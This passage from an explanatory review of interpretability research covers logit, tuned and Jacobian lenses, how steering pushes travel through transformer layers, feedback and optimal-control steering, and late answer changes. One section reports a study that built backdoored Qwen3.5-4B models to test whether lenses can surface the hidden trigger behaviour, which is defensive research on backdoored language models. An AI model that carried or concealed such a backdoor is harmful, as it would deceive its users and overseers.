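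Yet all three numbers had begun to rise together before 21 took the lead, so some refinement may occur alongside the ordered steps. Gurnee and colleagues also deliberately chose prompts that require an intermediate step, so we cannot tell from the results how often ordinary text involves one.

### Fitted slopes and average derivatives

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both multiply the stream by a matrix, but they disagree a lot because the matrices capture different things. The tuned lens uses a fitted matrix, which captures whatever usually goes with a state. If a state that encodes Mars and a request for its colour is usually followed by "red", the tuned lens will predict "red". The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which captures what a slightly stronger version of the state would add to the output, with the later blocks otherwise behaving as they do.

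Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when the two approaches would agree. Suppose y is the average final stream at the current and later positions, and a researcher fits a linear function to predict y from h with the smallest squared error. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, the fitted slope equals the average Jacobian:

Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = average of ∂y/∂h

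For example, let y = h³. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the fitted slope and the average derivative are both 3. If h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then y equals h, so the fitted slope is 1, but the derivative, 3h², is still 3.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that streams in transformers are far from Gaussian, because a few of their numbers can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This limits how far the theorem can explain the Jacobian lens, but helps explain why it differs from the tuned lens. The tuned lens also differs in that it predicts only the next token, has a constant term and minimises KL divergence rather than squared error.

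Ostrow and colleagues describe what the average favours by borrowing from the theory of Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small changes grow in a dynamical system. For a direction v of length 1, they write

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the final stream's response to a small change along v. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, give the share of the response that remains after averaging over later token positions (ρ_τ) and then over contexts (ρ_c). The lens therefore favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, persist over many tokens and are similar in different texts.

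The Jacobian lens can also miss a direction that affects the output in every context. Suppose block 3 of the worked network subtracted 1.5b in half of all contexts and added it in the other half. The average effect of b on a would be zero, so after block 1 the Jacobian lens would give a, as the logit lens does, even though b would affect the output every time. Ostrow and colleagues found that in four open language models, the singular values of the average Jacobian looked quite different from those of individual Jacobians, so the average may not describe what the model does on any particular input.

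None of the three factors depends on how much of the stream's variance lies along v. This fits a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues, who rebuilt streams from small sets of Jacobian-lens directions. Beyond what random directions could explain, these sets never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Most of what the stream contains therefore can't easily be put into words using the lens.

### Tests by other researchers

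Several people outside Anthropic have tried the Jacobian lens on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with a small replication, compared it with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens gave "spiders" from layer 21, ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, and then gave body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

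*JLence*, a code repository, documents a larger replication on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10. The logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle of the network and did not rank it near the top until about layer 22. In Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" reached the top at layer 25 with the Jacobian lens and at layer 31 with the logit lens.

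This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens finds relevant words earlier, but weaker evidence that the models work in two steps, because Paris is closely associated with the Eiffel Tower and could appear without any reasoning about France. In Gemma 2 9B, "France" and "Paris" appeared together rather than one after the other.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens varies by model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens at predicting the model's top token in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's top token 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens results did not replicate on that older model family. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that the Jacobian lens was modestly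 better at finding correct answers that Minerva-7B had suppressed. The study counted an answer as found if it ranked in the top ten. In four prompts, the correct token ranked eighth or ninth under the Jacobian lens but 17th to 21st under the logit lens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a more practical test, looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They built backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each model's weights, and decoded them into tokens. Using the Jacobian lens instead of the logit lens improved the typical rank of a word describing the backdoor in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely helped when they combined the rankings from all layers, because it promoted the same irrelevant tokens at many depths. Scanning the Jacobian lens's readings for suspicious words is therefore likely to turn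 up similar false leads.

### Noise in the early layers

In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens mostly gives tokens that make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens fails to read. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the lens's errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian streams are smaller at layers closer to the output. They also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts, which suggests that the other positions mostly add noise.

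*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* goes further by changing how the derivatives are computed, while leaving the model's outputs alone. When working backwards from the output, the method:

- treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant
- treats the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function as a constant
- splits credit evenly between two parts of the MLP that multiply each other.

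These rules stop errors from building up over many layers. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the modified lens decoded "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the ordinary Jacobian lens decoded it at layer 14. On the word "Verona", the modified lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the ordinary lens ranked it below 1,000th.

The improvement was largest in the biggest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and absent in the smallest ones, so part of the early noise comes from the method. The modified quantity is no longer a true derivative, though, so separate evidence is needed that its directions affect the model's computation. The post gives some evidence from 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, ablating the modified lens's direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than ablating the other lenses' directions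 did. "Japan" at layer 2 may still be only a stored association with sushi, which later blocks use to answer the question.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested a version of the Jacobian lens that combines similar backward rules with separate averages for different kinds of position. It ranked the backdoor's words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. Unlike the ordinary version, it also learns from labelled examples of intermediate steps, so the gain does not come from the backward rules alone.

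### Why decodable does not mean used

Information is decodable if some method can recover it from the stream. It is used if changing it would change what the model does on that input. Information can be decodable without being used. For example, the worked network's stream could include a third number, c, that always equals the starting value of b but that no block reads.

A tuned lens at the start is trained to predict the final score, a − 3b + 1. Since b and c are always equal in training, any weights on them that sum to −3 fit equally well. If both weights start at zero, training will lower each to −1.5. The lens then gives the right score, 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = −1. But if a researcher sets c to 0, the reading changes to 0.5, which corresponds to answer A, while the network still outputs −1 and answers B. The Jacobian lens avoids this mistake because the derivative with respect to c is zero.

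Belrose and colleagues checked whether their lens relied on unused information of this kind. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that most affected the lens, then erased each one from the model's own stream. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions the model uses, at least late in a small model. But the lens's output is not necessarily the step the model is carrying out, as when it gives "red" in place of "Mars".

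The Jacobian lens has a different weakness. It shows what a state tends to do across many contexts, but the model may not use the state that way in the present one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on eight passages that did not name their own language. The language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks, but the model relied on that representation in only two. When the researchers swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another, such as Spanish with French, the model named the wrong language and chose an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in the original language and could tell when a passage switched languages partway through.

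This separation may not hold in smaller models. In the *JLence* experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters, a similar exchange made the models both name French and continue the passage in French. The difference could come from scale or from how the two groups chose and applied the exchange.

A model can also use information that the Jacobian lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke its lines at about the right column, which requires tracking the number of characters. Number tokens were almost entirely absent from the lens's readings during this task, but they appeared when the researchers asked the model how long the line was.

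Some of these gaps arise because the lens has one direction per token, and many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear whether the model is counting a spider's legs or only processing text that mentions them.

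## Whether an activation intervention lasts

A lens only reads the residual stream. Researchers also write to it, usually by adding a steering vector, and they want the change to last. That can mean three things:

- The pushed vector persists, so the stream in later blocks still differs from the ordinary run in the same direction.
- The behaviour persists, so the model goes on acting differently over many generated tokens.
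- The effect is similar across prompts, so a vector that works on one question works on others.

An intervention can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so each needs its own evidence.

### How a push travels

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the stream after block l. To first order, each later block k multiplies the difference by its Jacobian, M_k:

change in h_L ≈ M_L … M_(l+2) M_(l+1) δ

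In a transformer, the full product also includes routes through attention to later positions.

The final a in the worked network is −1, so it must rise by more than 1 to change the answer from B to A. The second column of the table shows how much the final a changes per unit of push along a or along b.

| Where the push is made | Effect on final a, per unit of (a, b) | Lower b by more than | Or raise a by more than |
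|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | (1, −3) | 1/3 | 1 |
| After block 1 | (1, −1.5) | 2/3 | 1 |
| After block 2 | (1, −1.5) | 2/3 | 1 |
| After block 3 | (1, 0) | No effect | 1 |

A push on b has the largest effect before block 1, because that block doubles it, and has no effect after block 3 reads b. A push on a has the same effect wherever it is applied.

The example also shows that whether a vector persists is a separate question from whether it changes the answer. Adding (0.4, 0) before block 1 changes the final stream by exactly (0.4, 0), so the vector persists, but the answer is still B. Adding (0, −0.4) changes the final stream by (1.2, −0.8), which points 56 degrees away from the added vector, and the answer becomes A.

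These figures hold for pushes of any size because every block in the worked network is linear or adds a constant. A transformer's blocks are neither. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use a standard bound on the error of the linear approximation for one block:

error ≤ ½ K ‖δ‖²

where K limits how fast the block's Jacobian changes as the stream moves. If the block stretches δ by a factor g, the linear estimate has length g‖δ‖, and the error is certain to stay below a tenth of that while ‖δ‖ is less than g/(5K). The approximation is therefore least dependable in directions that the block shrinks. Over many blocks, each block's error also passes through all the later ones.

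### What trained models do with a push

If blocks converge on one estimate, they should remove the effect of an intervention. The weaker form of refinement, in which the loss only falls with depth, does not imply this. An ensemble of short paths should dilute the intervention, since each path responds a little and the other contributions keep accumulating. On the circuit view, the model should respond strongly if some component reads the direction of the intervention, and hardly at all otherwise.

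Most of the evidence does not fit the idea that later layers generally wash out an intervention. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) reports that steering turned the last token's residual stream away from its ordinary direction by about 12 degrees at the steered layer and over 40 degrees at the final layer. If the later blocks had not responded to the steering, the angle would normally have shrunk as the stream's norm grew, so their response must have increased it.

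*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes to the residual stream's direction with changes of the same initial size to its length alone. By the final layer, the changes in direction had grown 24.8-fold and the changes in length 7.8-fold. Some of this growth may only reflect the stream's growing norm, because the study measured absolute distances. The gap between the two figures is more informative. Normalisation is a plausible cause of the gap, because it removes most of a change in length from the next block's input.

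In at least one clear case, the effect of an intervention mostly fades in later layers. Diffusion language models produce text by repeatedly cleaning up a noisy draft, and *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes attempts to alter such a model's internal estimate of how far along it is in this process. After an intervention at layer 6, a probe (a small model trained to read the estimate from activations) showed the estimate drifting back until it almost matched that of an ordinary run in the final blocks. Interventions towards extreme values left a lasting difference. The probe measures only this estimate, so other effects of the intervention may have lasted.

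The effect of a push depends heavily on its direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random push falls in directions that have no first-order effect on the output. This agrees with the low effective rank of measured Jacobians and explains why random vectors of the same length as a steering vector usually have little effect.

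An intervention can also keep its effect while losing its original direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to reproduce the reasoning gains of reinforcement learning. Vectors at different layers gave similar performance, but the shift caused by an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. This suggests that the early vector does not simply turn into a later one as it passes through the network. The model seems to have several places where an intervention can improve its reasoning, as it would if the computation had several steps.

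### Plateaus and sudden jumps

For larger pushes, the response may be far from proportional. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the last token's stream after the first layer, giving vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with that stream replaced by

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final stream moved.

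In Qwen2-0.5B, one pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. They interpret this as movement within a single region.

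They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly, so the stable regions are learned. The regions are also large, since crossing one boundary coincided with hundreds or thousands of sign changes in the MLP gates. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

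On an activation plateau, the final stream hardly moves, so an unchanged answer is not enough to establish one. In the worked network, lowering b by 0.3 before block 1 leaves the answer at B but moves the final a from −1 to −0.1.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some evidence of where in the network the sudden choice occurs. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which a country's embedding was a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the stream moved smoothly between its positions for the two pure cases as the weights changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country's position or the other's and switched abruptly when the weights crossed a threshold.

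This looks like convergence towards several possible states rather than one. Small pushes shrink if they stay within a region, and pushes that cross a boundary grow. A component that acts only above a threshold would also produce plateaus, so they fit the circuit view as well.

### Feature-specific error correction

A model might benefit from suppressing some small changes to its activations. Many researchers think that language models use superposition, representing more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature causes faint false signals along others. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress this interference while still responding to real features.

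Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pushes along one candidate feature with pushes along a mixture of two. They changed the stream after layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. To keep the stream's length fixed, they rotated it through an angle α towards a direction d:

new stream = cos α × h + sin α × ‖h‖ × d

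where d has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. For each direction, they found the angle at which the response passed a set threshold and so left the plateau.

They repeated this for mixtures, cos φ × d₁ + sin φ × d₂, and fitted an exponent p to the angles:

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the angles needed to leave the plateau along each direction alone. If both directions are equally sensitive and mixed equally, leaving the plateau takes a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as along either direction alone. That factor is 1 when p is 2, about 1.05 when p is 2.3, 1.12 when p is 3, and 1.41 when p is infinite and only the larger component counts.

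An exponent p above 2 therefore means the model is less sensitive to mixtures than to the pure directions. When p is 2, the response depends on a quadratic formula, which can single out at most as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions. That is too few if the model has more features than dimensions.

The main results come from Gemma-2-9B.

| Direction | How the researchers chose it | Mean p | 95% interval |
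|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Feature learned by a network that splits the stream into a few active parts | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | Search for directions that most change a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
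| Principal component | Direction of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Chosen at random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median exponent p for contrastive directions was 2.30. Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

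This is good evidence that the models treat these directions specially. The random-difference control is particularly useful because its directions come from real activations and lack only a shared concept. The result also goes beyond what a Jacobian can show, because the squared length of a linear response is quadratic. A linear response could produce p above 2 for one pair if the two directions' effects partly cancelled, but it would produce p below 2 for pairs whose effects reinforced each other. The consistent excess across 318 pairs makes a linear explanation less likely.

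The effect is small, however, changing the size of push needed for an equal mixture by about 5%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true figure may be higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy denoising network with known features, p was 3–3.4 for the true directions and 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so its numbers may not transfer.

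Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect general robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual states back towards familiar ones, instead of error correction. A high exponent p does not show that a direction is a feature, because their preliminary searches for directions with high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Swapping one concept for another

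The Jacobian lens is a more practical way to choose a direction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the residual stream's components along two lens directions, such as "Soccer" and "Rugby". The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

To see whether the lens directions were special, they also built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 lens directions, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder.

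Swapping the small part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part. Holding the relevant lens components at their ordinary values reduced the 5% to zero, so the large part's effect also depended on the lens directions.

This supports the circuit view's prediction that a push matters only in directions that later components read. But the lens selects directions by their average effect on the output, so some advantage was to be expected. The researchers also scaled both parts to the same length, although the small part makes up only about a quarter of the original vector's length. The result therefore shows that the small part is far more effective per unit of length, but not that it produces most of the original vector's effect at its original size.

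The advantage was smaller when the concept was an unspoken step in a two-step question. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the lens components were held fixed. Swapping the intermediate concept had its effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer did, which matches the timing in the worked network, where a push on b has to come before block 3.

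These swaps do not show that a single push survives, because Gurnee and colleagues applied them at many layers and positions.

### Lasting over generated tokens

Most steering methods make a behaviour last by repeating the intervention. The code described in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an emotion vector at three layers for every generated token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same practice at one layer. A model that stays cheerful under repeated steering has not necessarily retained any effect of the first intervention.

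A push made only once can affect later tokens in two ways. It can change which token the model writes, which then becomes part of the input. It can also change the streams that later positions attend to. This second effect should be weak for pushes in late layers, because Csordás and colleagues found that later tokens reuse little of what the second half of the network computes.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, fixes the text in advance and applies a brief push to one layer, so the push can act only through the model's activations and not through the text it generates. The push caused structured changes in the features active at later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This spread through the layers does not establish that a change in behaviour persists over a long answer.

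Gurnee and colleagues found stronger evidence of a delayed effect. They told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added one lens direction, such as "lightning", throughout the user's message but not during the reply. In most trials, the model named the concept only when it came to report the thought. The added information therefore remained available across many tokens and affected the output only when the task called for it.

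Repeated pushes can sustain a behaviour while making the answers worse. Morise steered a model towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Stronger steering produced the intended kind more often but eventually made the text less fluent. Four of the seven kinds reached a success rate above 90%, while one peaked at about 60%.

### Similar effects across prompts

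A single vector can work on many prompts only if the later blocks respond to it in much the same way each time. Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians from 50 different inputs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 for prompts about the same concept.

The score compares the main output directions of a layer's response, weighted by strength, but not the input directions that produce it, which matter just as much for steering. Two Jacobians could therefore score 1 even if they responded to different input directions. Moderate differences at each layer can also accumulate across the network, which may be why Ostrow and colleagues found that individual end-to-end Jacobians looked quite different from their average.

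The success of lens swaps can vary a lot. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as what a country's capital or language is. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The best predictor of success was how strongly the original concept was present along its lens direction before the swap, which suggests checking that the model is using a direction on a given prompt before steering along it.

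### Steering with feedback

Control theory studies how to keep a system near a target despite disturbances. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply it to the layers of a transformer. Their error e_k is the average stream on prompts with the desired property minus the average on prompts without it, measured at layer k. If the researchers add a vector u_k, the error at the next layer is

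e_(k+1) = A_k e_k − A_k u_k + w_k

where A_k is the average Jacobian and w_k collects everything the linear model leaves out, including differences between prompts.

Ordinary steering adds a multiple of the current error, which engineers call proportional control. It leaves part of the error in place when the disturbance continues. Suppose the error is a single number, A is 1, the disturbance w is 0.1 at every layer, and the correction u is half the error. The error then settles at 0.2, because each layer's correction reduces it to 0.1 and the disturbance raises it back to 0.2.

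Nguyen and colleagues add two terms. An integral term sums the errors from earlier layers, so it keeps growing until the remaining error disappears. This can cause overshoot, which a derivative term reduces by responding to how fast the error is changing. The combination, known as PID control, is standard in industry.

The error provably stays bounded if the disturbance is bounded, the proportional term makes each layer shrink the error, and the integral term is not too strong. The integral term can remove only the part of a steady disturbance that steering can reach. These conditions concern an average error over prompts, so they do not guarantee the right behaviour on any particular prompt. A transformer also has only a few dozen blocks, each different, so the error may not settle before the last one.

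In the toxicity tests, the models continued 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text. PID steering lowered the rate of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama3-8B. The best proportional version reached 0.68% and 1.21%. The extra terms lowered the average rate in both models, but the margins of error overlap, so their benefit is uncertain. MMLU scores fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama.

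### Planning pushes across layers

PID steering reacts to errors but does not predict how later blocks will change the effect of an intervention. Skifstad and colleagues point out that it also computes its vectors in advance, so it adds the same ones whatever state the model is in. Their method uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a technique from the 1960s that accounts for both the effects of later blocks and the model's current state.

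The method works in three steps:

1. For each layer, the researchers choose a feature direction v_k and a target strength for it.
2. They compute each block's Jacobian at the average stream of the desired prompts. Working backwards from the last layer, they find the pushes that best trade the remaining error against the size of the pushes.
3. While the model runs, they measure the actual strength of the feature at the last token and scale each push by the distance from the target.

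Suppose we want to raise the final a by 1 in the worked network while keeping the sum of the pushes' squared lengths as small as possible. We can push before block 1 and after every block. If we push only a, the best plan is to push by 0.25 at each of the four places, which gives a sum of 0.25. The best plan overall, which uses the sensitivities in the earlier table, gives a sum of only 0.057. Its largest push comes before block 1 and mostly lowers b.

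The method reuses one set of Jacobians, because recomputing them for every token would be slow, and assumes they are similar across prompts. The researchers prove a bound on the stream's distance from the planned path. The bound sums the initial distance, the mismatch in the plan and the ½K‖δ‖² errors, each multiplied by the later layers' response under control. It shrinks with depth only if the controlled layers contract strongly enough. Ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B stayed within the bound, but the researchers estimated K from sampled runs, so the bound may fail on unusual inputs.

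The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations. "Live PID" is a version that Skifstad and colleagues built to respond to the model's actual state.

| Model | No steering | PID steering, re-run | Live PID | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | Not given | 0.28 | 0.22 |

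The linear-quadratic method reduced toxicity by a factor of 17 to 43 in these models. Skifstad and colleagues report a reduction of about 30-fold to more than 50-fold, which is higher than these rates imply. The exact factor is uncertain because a rate of 0.12% is only about six continuations in 5,000. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the live version of the PID method brought an improvement but the original did not, which suggests that feedback from the actual state matters. Planning brought a further large improvement in three models and a small one in the fourth.

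Strong control of one feature can still disturb other things the model does. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the method raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55.3 to 84.7, but the MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing toxicity raised the perplexity of the text from 8.95 to 12.26.

### Knowing where an answer forms is not enough

Both control methods intervene at every layer, so they don't need to find the right one. Many other studies first locate where a model makes a decision and then intervene there. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) tested whether locating the decision predicts how well the intervention works.

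They collected solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The problems were 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts, and the five models had 14 to 72 billion parameters. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and used the logit lens to find the layer at which the wrong sign led the correct one by the most. In 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, this layer was in the last quarter of the network.

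They then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few late layers that contributed most to the sign. At the highest strength, this changed between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs in new examples. The effect depended on the direction, since random vectors of the same size changed only 1 of 923.

Phi-4 was the clearest exception. The lead peaked late in 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors, yet the intervention changed only about 4% of the signs in each task. Two measurements help explain the small effect. About 15 late MLPs all contributed to the sign, and on determinants the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits (the lead in the worked network is 1). Neutralising the 15 MLPs that contributed most lowered the lead by only 1.34.

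The study's measure of location is weak, however. Under the logit lens, the lead often peaks late whether an answer is right or wrong, and in most of the models it also peaked late on simple subtraction. The peak marks where the lead is largest, which may be well after the model has settled the sign. A better test of location is to remove the chosen layers' contribution and see whether the lead collapses. Even this test did not predict steerability. Removing the contribution had almost no effect in Mistral-Small, but steering changed 69 of that model's 91 wrong minus signs in integration.

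Agarwal and colleagues suggest that steering works when layers always favour a minus sign and fails when they amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Llama-3.3-70B counts against this because it is their clearest example of amplification, yet steering changed 13 of the 14 wrong minus signs in its new integration solutions. The size of the chosen sign's lead and the number of layers contributing to it seem to explain the Phi-4 results better. Redundant layers fit the path ensemble view, and they may also compensate for one another through self-repair.

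A successful push could also make correct answers wrong. On determinants, the push that changed Llama's wrong minus signs also changed 131 of 138 correct ones, but it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction represented "minus" and carried no information about whether a minus was correct.

Agarwal and colleagues scored these changes at the sign itself, with the earlier text fixed. When they let models continue freely after strong pushes, many solutions ended without a readable answer, so they could not measure at scale whether correcting the sign also corrected the solution.

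## Late changes to the model's answer

The wrong signs that Agarwal and colleagues studied tended to have their largest lead late in the network, but so did many correct ones, so timing alone is a poor indicator of error. Several groups have looked for a more specific pattern, a late answer change, in which a lens ranks one candidate answer first through much of the network and a different one first at the end. If the earlier answer was right, it can look as though the model had the right answer and then lost it.

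Anyone who claims that a model changes its answer late has to say which lens they used, because the result can depend on it. In the worked network, the answer changes from A to B at block 3 under the logit lens but is B at every depth under the Jacobian lens.

### Four kinds of late change

At least four different events can make a readout switch late:

- The lens misreads the earlier state, so the switch is an artefact.
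- The stream already contains the information behind the final answer, but later blocks have yet to turn it into logits. This is delayed expression.
- Attention brings in new information from another position.
- The model has settled on a concept, and the last blocks convert it into the token that has to come next.

The worked network shows delayed expression, because b is present from the start and block 3 turns it into support for B. Small changes to the network produce an artefact or a late arrival instead. The readings below are taken at the start and after each block, and positive readings favour A.

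| Version of the network | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact: the network stores its score with the sign reversed, and block 3 reverses it back | 1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Delayed expression: the original network | 1, 1, 2, −1 | −2, −2, −1, −1 |
| New information: b starts at 0, and attention in block 3 adds −3 to a | 1, 1, 2, −1 | 1, 1, 2, −1 |

Both lenses switch when the information is new to that position. They disagree in the other two versions, so comparing them cannot distinguish an artefact from delayed expression. Pushing *a* can distinguish the two. In the original network, raising *a* by more than 1 before block 3 changes the final answer to A, so *a* does support A. In the artefact version, raising *a* strengthens B, so the lens reading of *a* as support for A was wrong.

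Describing how a model converts its answer into an output token requires considering more tokens than A and B. For example, if a multiple-choice question lists Paris as option C, a lens may give "Paris" in the middle of the network and "C" at the end, even though no rival answer has replaced Paris.

### The switch to the output token

This last kind of change is routine. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a prompt that told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model counted to five, and under the Jacobian lens, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top, while "halfway" and "done" tracked its progress through the count. In the final few layers, the readings switched to the token the model was about to output, without any change in the model's answer.

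Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern across a large body of text. In the early layers, the lens's top tokens almost never matched the model's predicted next token. They matched it slightly more often through the middle of the network and much more often in the last few layers, from about 92% of the way through. The top concept often stayed the same over several neighbouring positions in the middle layers, but changed from token to token in the last layers.

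Part of this switch comes from the lens itself. Few blocks remain near the output, so the average Jacobian approaches the identity matrix and the Jacobian lens turns into the logit lens. The two lenses' agreement in the last few layers is therefore not independent confirmation. A detector that looked only for a late change in the top token would flag many ordinary positions.

### Answers the logit lens finds late

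Models also often seem to carry information about their answer many layers before the logit lens can read it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses like the tuned lens on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer of the two largest models, the trained lens already ranked the model's eventual token first at about 20% of positions. The logit lens ranked it first at almost no positions until near the last layer.

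They divided each network into three phases according to how quickly the directions read by the trained lens changed from layer to layer. In the last phase, which covered 21% of the depth on average, the updates were large and concentrated in a few directions. These updates wrote the winning token in a form the unembedding could read. Deeper models had a longer middle phase, but their last phase had nearly the same number of layers.

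A switch under the logit lens in the last fifth of a network may therefore only mark where an existing answer becomes readable. The 20% figure needs some caution because many next tokens are easy to guess from the current token alone, and a lens trained on more than 200 million tokens can learn such pairs. Early success on those tokens does not show that the model has already worked out a difficult answer.

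### Text that contradicts an image

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models reach the right answer and then change it. The researchers studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Each question came with an image and a passage that contradicted it, such as a picture of a red car and a passage in which the car was blue. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly five times out of five when the passage agreed with the image.

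At each layer, they applied the model's output matrix to the stream and computed

log [P(image's answer) / P(text's answer)]

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this ratio stayed positive on average when the model resisted the misleading text. When the model followed the text, the ratio was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones.

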